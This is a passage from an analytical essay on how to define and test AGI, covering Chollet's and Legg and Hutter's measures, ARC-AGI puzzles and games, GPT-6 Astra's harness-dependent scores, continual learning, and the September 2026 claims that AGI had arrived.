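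Even with an exact score, we still wouldn't know where weak AGI ends and strong AGI begins, because the formula does not include human performance. Legg and Hutter were not sure that a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing the senses.

### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet saw that specialisation as a reason to measure machines against people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can sensibly test. His main complaint, though, is about measuring skill at all. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or adding training data, so a high score need not show any intelligence. What matters is how efficiently a system turns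 what it knows and experiences into new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of the solution the system had before it started learning. Experience is how much useful new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution it could get neither from its priors nor from repeating what worked during practice. The full definition also weights each task by how much we care about it and averages over all the tasks and the ways the learning could go.

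Suppose two systems learn a new card game and end up playing it equally well. The numbers are invented.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B needed less practice, but only because its developer had built in most of the strategy. A scores six times as high because it worked out far more for itself.

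Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, because it also measures information by the length of the shortest program. Secret training data creates a more practical problem, because outsiders can still measure a system's skill, the formula's numerator, but not the priors in its denominator.

Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that everything we call intelligence reduces to efficient learning. A retired judge who struggles to learn how to use a new phone may still be extremely good at weighing evidence.

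### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published a test alongside the definition, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grid might contain a hollow shape and the second the same shape filled with yellow. The puzzles avoid words and school knowledge, and require only assumptions that people seem to have from infancy, such as that objects don't vanish and that some of them pursue goals. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

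Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, while they improved at almost everything else. Scores rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. It uses the same kind of grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps, so a typical one takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

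Models caught up with that version too, but perhaps not only by getting better at learning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on many similar puzzles. The puzzles' data uses a number for each colour, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly took 3 to be green and 6 to be magenta, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test. A developer can also have a model generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. In Chollet's terms, the model then has much more experience, and its score reflects skill at that type of puzzle.

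ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to find out by trying things, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers designed them to differ from the public ones.

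The score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline for the number of actions and *a* is the number the AI took. It is capped slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can't. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model could therefore do better than most people while scoring well below 100%. At the launch in March, though, no leading model reached 1%.

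### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one set of private games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a second run with the other harness, Astra took fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median human who completed the level, and about half as many on average.

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI complained in July that the official setup made its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the reasoning and using summaries raised that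 model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Lost reasoning does not seem to explain the whole gap. When ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the adapter. A fuller record of the game presumably helps too.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly points out that the headline figure depends on the adapter. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% mixes two harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold gain in two months. But the title goes too far, because the adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, as the human testers could. By contrast, in one of the foundation's experiments, a harness designed around particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from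 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

The 99.9% score is the better measure of how well Astra can learn a short game, and the 62.7% score shows how well it does when it has to decide what to write down. The foundation has reasons to keep both scores. It argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that giving every model the same minimal setup makes scores easier to compare, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with that setup.

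Other models soon reached similar scores. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the one from the adapter. The 81.2% that others have reported for Fable 5.2 may come from a different setup. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so the games seem to test something more than the puzzles do.

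The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But it said at the launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and most people who finish one do so within minutes. Real work often has neither fixed rules nor a definite way to win, and no set of 135 games could represent "any skill". Aguilera Briones objects that tests like these may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Because the games require so little knowledge, a very low score was good evidence that a model could not learn as people do, but a perfect score only removes that evidence and does not show that the model can.

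### Did language make models general?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think models became general long before they could play these games. According to Musser, their 2023 essay based this on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well requires knowing a lot about the world as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is therefore "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People can lose language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Language models don't separate language from other abilities so cleanly, so they can attempt anything a user can describe.

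The argument is less convincing as an account of learning, because a model "not trained to do" a task may still have been trained on related text. It may never have been given exercises in summarising contracts, but its training text contained a vast number of summaries and contracts. ARC-AGI-1 tested tasks unlike anything in that text, and in March 2026 language models without the extra training in reasoning still did poorly on it. The models of 2023 could pick up some tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which is a real form of learning. Their range is therefore a good case for calling them weak AGI, but it doesn't show that they could learn a really unfamiliar task as a person would.

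Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole Internet or use vast amounts of computing to answer the simplest query. His objection to the models concerns the denominator of Chollet's formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared systems that were about equally accurate on ARC-AGI and found that their efficiency differed by more than a factor of a thousand. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that paid for one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

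One possible reply to Bach is that training does for a model what evolution did for the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet anticipated this. Genes carry little information, so evolution could have given us a few general assumptions about objects and space but not the contents of a library. The difference between how much models and people read is therefore real. But Bach wants a system that has read far less than we have and still learns better, and no person meets that standard. Much of the training also happens only once, since each copy of a trained model only has to learn what is new. The data and computing a machine needs for its next skill are a better guide to whether it can take on unfamiliar work than what it needed for all the earlier ones. Bach's point is strongest where there is very little data to learn from, as with a rare disease or one firm's odd procedures.

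### Learning that lasts

Learning a job takes months, compared with minutes for a game, and requires continual learning, which means adding new skills over time without losing the old ones. Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. They normally freeze the weights before release, so deployed models learn nothing from their conversations (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026).

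Unfreezing a model's weights lets it keep learning, but new training tends to overwrite what it knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers have several workarounds, such as giving the model a database to search or adding a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones. Google has also designed networks in which some parts update as they run. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

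A simpler possibility is that notes are enough for a model to learn new skills. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models are getting better at using their own notes and summaries, and that this could become a quite useful form of continual learning. But notes can also distract a model. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note.

Byrnes thinks taking notes cannot replace updating a model's weights, for a reason he explains in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He strongly predicts that a model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed could not build on those ideas if it were given linear algebra textbooks to read in a session. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices, which depend on earlier ideas in turn. A person who studies for weeks changes her brain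 as she goes, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the fourth. But the model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the whole book afresh for each word it writes, in a limited number of steps. Its own notes only add to the text it has to interpret.

Another participant replied that a model can get around the limit on steps by writing down what it has understood so far in a form it can easily use later. Training could teach it to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. He agreed that current models would fail Byrnes's test, but thought that larger ones might pass and that a lot of valuable research doesn't require concepts that new.

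Nobody has tested whether notes would be enough for learning linear algebra. Astra's play offers a little evidence that they might be, because Astra invented a compact algebraic notation for each game's rules and then used it to plan. But these games rely on ideas that people have from infancy, so they don't require the player to build one unfamiliar concept on another, as linear algebra does.

### The forgetful model and the man without new memories

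Continued learning has some advantages as the line between weak and strong AGI. A system that can learn on the job can fill its own gaps, including ones no examiner thought of. Developers cannot satisfy the criterion just by training for another list of tasks. The criterion also fits the common view that a weak AGI can reason but lacks lasting memory.

A model that learns as well as a person within a session but then forgets everything could get full marks on ARC-AGI-3, because nothing learned in one game is needed for the next. Chollet's formula assumes for simplicity that a system starts each task with a blank state, so the model could do well on that too, although Chollet notes that researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning. Legg and Hutter's measure would penalise the forgetting, because some environments last much longer than a session and reward an agent for remembering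 how they began. These definitions of intelligence all involve learning, but they differ on whether the learning has to last.

Henry Molaison lost his memory to surgery but clearly kept his general intelligence, so not every grade of AGI should require continued learning. The requirement is more reasonable for strong AGI, if "strong" means being able to take over a job without someone else supplying the memory. Neither Molaison nor the forgetful model could do that in most jobs.

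Molaison could still learn some things, however. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he got better over three days, though each day he did not remember having tried it before. He kept the skill but not the memory of practising it. A frozen model with a file of notes is nearly the reverse, because it can look up what happened yesterday but does not become more skilled. Anyone who uses "continued learning" as a test therefore has to specify whether skills or memories must last, and most jobs need both.

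A test based on learning also has to specify the level and range of ability a system must reach. The algorithms that choose posts on social media learn continuously from their users and are still narrow AI. A machine that learned steadily but never got beyond the abilities of a small child would not be strong AGI either. A system that no longer learns after training can also be very powerful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, expects that language models would have a transformational impact even without continual learning.

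With those additions, examiners could test for it fairly directly. They could place the system and a human newcomer in an unfamiliar workplace for a few months, give both new tasks at the start and the end, and compare how much each improved. They would also have to check that the system had kept its earlier abilities. If Byrnes is right about notes, a system that relied on them would fall behind wherever the work depended on new ideas that build on one another.

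Passing this test could also make a system's earlier safety tests less reliable. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if models keep learning afterward. Unlike a frozen model, one that has spent three months learning on the job might no longer be the system that the examiners approved.

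## The September 2026 claims and whether to keep the term

In September 2026 two of the best-known people in the AI industry said that AGI had arrived. Both were referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so we can apply every definition to one system and compare the results.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day see it as the arrival of AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

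Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it had turned out to be a "blurry thing". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remarks as a claim about history, not a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without most of the features of today's phones, and on this reading Astra might begin an era in the same way. The reading is fair, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because later models could make it true even if Astra failed every test.

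Brockman could also speak more freely than a year earlier. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. By September 2026, Brockman said, AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more.

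Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang had an obvious interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. A bigger problem is that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about.

Neither man named a test. The Next Web says that Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and attributes it to the company's charter. The charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the shorter definition comes from elsewhere in OpenAI's writings. Even if Brockman meant the shorter one, it does not specify which humans the systems must surpass or at which tasks.

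### The replies

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Marcus was more favourable about the model itself. In his early notes on Astra, which gleem and others quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He was pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, since he had argued for years that AI needed them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where software can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended work.

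Astra achieved its most striking score on ARC Prize's games, but the organization did not call it AGI, and co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence did not yet support doing so. Walsh, an expert quoted by Information Age, said the games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of general intelligence.

OpenAI was also divided over the term. On the day of Huang's post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted it. Shortly before the launch, Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to calling it irrelevant marketing, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese essay on what would count as AGI really arriving.

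Anyone who thinks Astra was the first AGI also has to explain why its rivals were not. At launch, Astra scored 61 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026), the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was far better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games, so the case for a threshold between the two has to rest on learning, not general performance.

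### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is associated with the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so it used many. They include:

- the Turing test.
- the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.
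- the coffee test. A machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American describes it. People usually attribute it to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many of the jobs that people are paid for a machine can do.
- the robot-student test, in which a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree.
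- ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

The best direct evidence was for learning. ARC Prize had tested Astra itself and obtained the two scores that depend on the harness. OpenAI had also published scores for mathematics, software engineering, computer use and professional work. These range from 97.6% on the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 to 41.4% on AutomationBench, whose tasks 吴 considers closer to real office work.

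The Society's entry for the Turing and Lovelace tests is "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from Astra's predecessors. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, but this isn't guaranteed, especially when a result depended on the prompt. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test when prompted to act like an introverted teenager, but developers may not train newer models to do this well, since most people would rather use a model trained to be helpful.

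The published scores the Society collected do not cover making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, holding a job or earning a degree. Astra might well pass most written exams for a degree, but the exams are only part of the robot-student test. The student also has to work out what a vague assignment means, join a group project, and remember in the third year what it learned in the first.

The Society warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that software could check. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

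Combining different models' results is especially misleading when the question is about generality. Suppose a company has five models and ten tests, and each model passes a different two. The company can truthfully say that its AI has passed all ten, although no model has passed more than two. To see whether any of the models is general, we would need separate results for each one, with the harness stated.

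### Ten tasks and a bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that success would be strong evidence of generality. If AI succeeds, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even.

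Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious errors of fact.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two require expert ability:

5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
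6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

The other four are for the most able people in the world:

7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that software can check.

A panel of judges will decide, and can allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Some tailoring is therefore fine, but ten completely separate systems would not count. This standard is looser than the AGI Society's, since it might allow two or three systems to share the work.

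A system that did the first six tasks and the tenth would still need one more to pass. It would have to write at the level of a Pulitzer or Oscar winner, or make a Nobel-level discovery, which hardly anybody can do. The bet is therefore a poor test of whether a system has reached ordinary human level, though passing it would leave little doubt that the system is general.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because Marcus helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult, and then answered Huang with ten tasks that are partly superhuman. The timing doesn't support the charge, because the tasks come from Marcus's bet with Brundage, which is almost a year older than the definition and nearly two years older than Astra. But Forrester is right that the standards differ greatly. Brundage could lose the bet even if a machine matched a well-educated adult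 in every respect.

When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That seems too strict for the fourth and tenth tasks. Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the typical person who finished them, and it made the Navier–Stokes proof checkable. These results would give a judge plenty to consider, but they don't settle either task, since the bet covers "almost any" video game and proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics.

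### Applying the definitions to Astra

The table applies the definitions to Astra as it was in September 2026. "Not tested" includes cases where people have strong opinions but nobody has published the required test. The table omits Searle's strong AI, which no test of behaviour can decide, and universal intelligence, which has no threshold.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's generality | Met | Language models already attempted a huge range of tasks in 2023 |
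| Emerging AGI (DeepMind's levels) | Met | ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| Baby AGI (2025 proposal) | Met | Solves novel problems well within the human range |
| Weak AGI (2025 proposal) | Met | Reasons at human level, and may lack lasting memory |
| Strong AGI (2025 proposal) | Not met | Unreliable at ordinary office work |
| Legg's full AGI and Hassabis's AGI | Not met | Does not match the best people in every field |
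| OpenAI's charter | Not met | Much paid work is physical, and Astra fails many office tasks |
| Togelius's economic definition | Not met | Well short of 90% of non-physical work |
| Byrnes's AGI | Not met | Cannot learn every job without more work by developers |
| Half of all jobs, or the employment test | Not met | Many jobs need a body |
| Weak Metaculus list | Not tested | No Loebner-style contest, and no record of every room in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
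| Strong Metaculus list | Not tested | No two-hour Turing test or model car |
| Competent AGI or higher | Not tested | No agreed set of tasks |
| AGI Score of 100% | Not tested | No published score, and 90% is the most it could get without lasting memory |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Not tested | No published profile |
| ARC Prize's AGI | Not tested | Short games cover only a few of the skills people can learn |
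| Learning a job over several months | Not tested | No comparison with a human newcomer |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not tested | No month-long search for failures |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Not tested | Astra has read about relativity |
| $100 billion in profits | Not tested | Astra had only just gone on sale |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not tested | The judges have not ruled |
| Coffee test | Not tested | Nobody has put Astra in charge of a robot in a stranger's kitchen |
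| Robot-student test | Not tested | Nobody has enrolled it |

Astra meets four of the 23 definitions, fails six and has not been properly tested on the other 13. The four it meets require range, or reasoning within a single session. Models from 2023 or 2024 arguably met three of those four, so those three give no reason to date AGI to September 2026.

Some of the "not met" verdicts are judgements. We can't tell whether a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is bad without knowing how an average office worker does on the same tasks. Before Astra came out, Todd considered a related threshold, that people would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and found that the models available then clearly had not reached it. He also rejected the common defence that the intelligence is already there and only lacks the right harness, because building that harness is a large part of the work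 and we don't have AGI until someone has built it.

The models that followed Astra in 2026 mostly add evidence rather than change the verdicts. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored above 97% on ARC Prize's games, so an argument for AGI based on those games now applies to several models. But when Epoch AI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 real work from its office, neither met the standard it expects of employees, so the two economic definitions remain unmet. The Navier–Stokes proof might satisfy the ninth task if the judges of the bet counted mathematics as science, but the credit would go to OpenAI's internal model.

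### Disagreements about facts and about words

A disagreement is about words if both sides would predict the same result for every test of Astra. Agüera y Arcas has thought since 2023 that language models are AGI, while Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text. Even if they agreed on how much text a model was trained on, how much its answers cost and which tasks it fails, they would still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because Agüera y Arcas uses the word for a wide range of abilities and Bach uses it for efficient learning.

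Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, disagree about facts. They accept the same ten tasks as evidence and the same judges, but they differ about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Other factual disagreements include how well Astra's skill with games carries over to messy work, how often it would satisfy an employer, and whether a system that keeps notes can learn a job as a person does. All of these questions have answers, even if the tests to find them would be expensive.

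The dispute over memory is partly about words and partly about facts. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt to its user. This is a view about whether the scratchpad counts as part of the system, and it doesn't settle whether the scratchpad works as well as human memory over several months.

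We cannot classify the argument between Huang and Marcus until Huang says what he means. If he means that Astra can attempt almost any task on a computer, Marcus may agree with him about the model and object only to the label. If he means that it can replace most workers, they disagree about the facts, and the evidence so far favours Marcus.

### The case against the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks AI's progress has made the term "AGI" almost useless. She compares the concept to a cloud of related definitions, which is a good landmark from far away. In the early 2000s every AI system was narrow, so "AGI" usefully referred to something very different. The best systems are now inside the cloud, where they satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others.

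If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it will probably meet some long before others. The table supports Toner here, since Astra meets four definitions and fails six, and AI could take years to meet those six.

Toner also describes the practical harm. Three people can discuss AGI and may not find out that one means a 2025 model with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

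Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly to making AGI the goal of research. Besides the false impression of consensus, they describe other traps. One is that people present a choice of goals as purely technical when it depends on value judgments, such as which abilities are worth having. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A third is the "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck. The field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, and it could make the same mistake again if it puts everything into one goal.

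They recommend specific goals, many at once, and a wider range of people choosing them. This is good advice for a funding agency, which could support better weather forecasts or drug trials without mentioning AGI. But AGI researchers were once the ones who needed a field with more than one goal. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s other people thought anyone who even mentioned building a thinking machine was crazy. The authors also suggest that, if the field needs a single goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is better than AGI in most respects, but it is even vaguer.

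*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes the more political argument that the term's vagueness is useful to the people selling the technology, because it lets them promise endless abundance and avoid accountability for the money they spend. Huang's post fits this description quite well. Pachocki's essay does not, because although he works for the company that built Astra, he was asking the industry to slow down.

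Shannon Vallor's comparison with phlogiston is an objection to the idea of general intelligence itself. Once chemists discovered that burning combines a material with oxygen, they dropped the word "phlogiston" rather than redefining it. If general intelligence is like phlogiston, looking for the point at which a machine acquires it is a mistake, because there is no single thing to acquire.

### Replies

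Vallor's comparison of AGI to phlogiston is a good argument against treating AGI as a natural boundary, but it doesn't show that the word has no use. Phlogiston was part of a theory that predicted metals would get lighter when they burned, and they get heavier. "AGI" doesn't have to be part of a theory. As the 4gravitons post argues in reply, it can name a product, as "word processor" does.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a drive, which is clear from far away but becomes vague as the driver arrives. Someone leaving Chicago knows which way to go and roughly how long the trip will take. Near San Jose, the driver needs a street address, and people might argue about whether the trip is already over.

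This comparison is close to Toner's cloud, but it is more favorable to keeping the term. "Bay Area" is a useful name even though the area's edge is vague, because San Francisco is clearly inside it and Nevada is clearly outside. Likewise, Deep Blue was clearly not AGI, and a machine that could do everything the best people can do, and learn new jobs as well as they do, clearly would be. The vagueness is only a problem for systems like Astra, which are the ones people now want to discuss.

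Some disagreement about a word can be healthy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that "privacy" is contested too, and that this has helped the concept adapt to new technology. Nobody concludes that we should stop talking about privacy. But a privacy law has to specify which data a company may keep, and a contract or law about AGI would need similar detail.

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, denies that reaching AGI would be a turning point and argues that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. The events of September were a small test of this claim, and the immediate result supports it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors didn't care. The declaration itself therefore changed little, though the systems it described could still have large effects.

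### Naming the threshold

People can keep the word and state each time which threshold they mean. Toner would go further and mostly replace it. For people who expect AI to change everything at some point, she suggests naming what would cause the change:

- AI that does all the research needed to improve AI, which could make progress much faster.
- AI that adapts as well as people, which could cause permanent job losses.
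- AI that can supply its own energy and chips, and so no longer needs people.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

These milestones could arrive in any order. A system could take over AI research while depending completely on people to build its power stations, and a conscious system might be bad at most jobs.

When OpenAI released Astra, it was already using a specific threshold, the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Roughly, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. According to Axios, the company slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold had these practical consequences within days, and no one has identified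 any from Brockman's opinion about AGI.

Specific thresholds have their own problems. People would argue about whether AI does "all the research needed to improve AI" in a laboratory where humans still approve the budget. The company that builds a model may also choose the threshold and judge the result, as OpenAI did with cybersecurity. And a list of thresholds can omit a danger that nobody has thought of, whereas a loose word like "AGI" could still cover it.

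Toner recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's. She admits that the word is vague too, but says it is still distant enough to be a useful landmark. One of her readers replied that people had already begun to stretch it in the same way. If so, it will also need replacing once systems get close to it. Replacing it should be easier if people are already used to stating the threshold they mean. Marcus could have checked a claim that "Astra is AGI in the sense that it learns short, unfamiliar games with fewer moves than most people", though it is much less exciting than Huang's.
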